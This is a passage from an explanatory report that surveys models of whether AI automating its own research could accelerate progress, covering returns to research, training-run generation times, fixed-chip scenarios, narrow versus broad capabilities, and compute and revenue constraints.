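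Progress could start to slow long before it reached that ceiling. In Forethought's model, r measures the returns to research, and progress slows once r is below 1. Forethought's middle estimate of r is 1.2 when AI first automates research. It lowered this figure from 1.7 because it expects returns to get worse before then. The model has r fall steadily as software approaches its limits. With the middle estimates, r drops below 1 after roughly a 70-fold gain, a sixth of the way to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale.

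### How quickly each round can happen

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) defines generation time as the time an improved AI takes to produce the next improvement. An agent can redesign its own scaffold in seconds, but designing better pretraining takes months. Ord expects quick loops like scaffold redesign to run out of gains soon if the rest of the system stays the same.

Research that needs little compute doesn't guarantee that the whole feedback loop speeds up, because frontier training runs can take three months or more. If a lab can't produce a new generation in less than three months, and each one is three times as capable as the last, capability rises 81-fold a year but the growth rate stays constant. To grow faster, the lab would have to make each generation a larger improvement than the last.

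Chan and colleagues suggest that a lab could avoid some of the wait for training runs by repeatedly improving one model through post-training. This could plausibly work for a while, but the gains are probably limited. More efficient training could also shorten the runs, though the lab would then have to choose between finishing sooner and using the savings to train a more capable model.

### More researchers on the same chips

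Tadepalli estimates whether AI progress could accelerate with fixed numbers of chips and human researchers. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research AI produces per unit of inference compute. For progress to accelerate, both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks.

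He measures the return on each as the number of doublings that result when cumulative research effort doubles. Both returns have to be above 1.

| | Main estimate | 95 percent range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

For capability, the return measures how fast a lab's maximum research output with unlimited AI labor rises as AI takes over more tasks. For efficiency, each doubling of research effort makes AI an estimated 2.1 times as efficient, just above the twofold gain needed for the next round to go as fast as the last. Efficiency had a lower return than capability in 80 percent of the simulations. An acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

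Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an acceleration. The simulations draw on evidence that varies widely. One source estimates that efficiency grows about 3.2-fold a year, and another estimates about 9 percent. The lower estimate counts only improvements that don't depend on scale, which a lab with fixed training runs can rely on most.

The model also leaves out experiment compute, so it doesn't settle whether scarce chips would stop an acceleration. Including experiment compute would lower the estimate for efficiency. If experiments count for half of research effort and σ is 1, twice as many AI researchers produce only 1.41 times the research effort, and the return falls to about 0.5. In the earlier model's compute-light direction, where experiments count for a fifth, the return would be about 0.9. Compute-light research would therefore raise the return a lot, but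 the main estimate would still be below 1. The range is wide enough that the true return could be above 1.

The result gives a lab short of chips a reason to look for ways to run its AI researchers with less compute, such as faster kernels and scaffolds that use fewer tokens. Those savings directly affect the return that is most likely to fall short.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could also keep getting better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call the skills that feed back into algorithm research narrow capabilities, and the skills that matter for the wider economy broad capabilities. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, because AI improves fastest on tasks whose results software can check.

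Suppose a lab's algorithmic efficiency doubles in four months, then in three, then in a little over two. If these doublings add four points, then two, then one to a test of broad capability, progress on the test slows from one point a month to less than half a point a month, even as efficiency improves faster. An outsider who followed only efficiency would see an acceleration and miss the slowdown in broad capability.

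Ord similarly argues that even unlimited compute might not help current methods master work that nobody can score clearly. An unlimited time horizon on METR's tests also wouldn't show that an AI was as capable as a human at everything, because the tests cover a limited range of computer work.

The lab's feedback loop needs only the capabilities used in AI research, but nobody knows how much of that research is narrow. Speeding up a kernel clearly is, while choosing a new research direction takes judgment that is hard to score. If the lab needs that judgment, slow progress in broad capabilities would weaken the loop.

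### What could keep the growth going

Compute-light research could help keep capabilities growing by reducing the compute that experiments need. Better algorithms alone don't do this in Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments model, where the size of useful experiments grows with the size of the final model. The lab would also need methods for predicting large-scale results from runs that keep getting smaller relative to the final model. A single improvement in prediction would increase the number of useful experiments only once, and methods that work differently at different scales would limit how small those runs could get.

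Savings in inference compute also let the lab run more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a second feedback loop, in which better models find ways to run AI with less compute and the extra researchers then improve training. This second loop could produce an acceleration even if the main loop were too weak to do so alone. They think the second loop is weak at present because agents' returns fell steeply after a few thousand dollars of spending in METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun. The loop would need agents that keep finding improvements as the lab runs more of them, which probably requires greater reach, as in the apple-picking model.

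Narrow gains could also lead to broad ones. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI trying to raise a benchmark score that discovers an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. Such an algorithm could pick up skills that nobody knows how to score. The lab would need its agents to discover a new way of learning, but agents have so far mostly adjusted settings and reused known ideas. The lab might also need large runs to test whether the discovery worked at scale.

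The lab could also use its gains to buy more chips, since better models earn more revenue, and more compute makes the models better still. Cunningham and colleagues report that revenue has grown about threefold a year, but labs fund most of their spending with investors' money. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it went public in November 2026. A lab that impressed investors with gains from research that needs little compute might therefore be able to buy chips long before its revenue could cover them.

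Revenue would grow only if the gains were in work that customers pay for, so faster progress in narrow capabilities alone might not be enough. The lab would also need data centers to house the chips, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Chips and data centers take much longer to build than software takes to change, so using revenue to add compute would probably be too slow to sustain a spurt that would otherwise last only a few months. If the lab couldn't buy more chips at any price, extra revenue wouldn't relieve the shortage.
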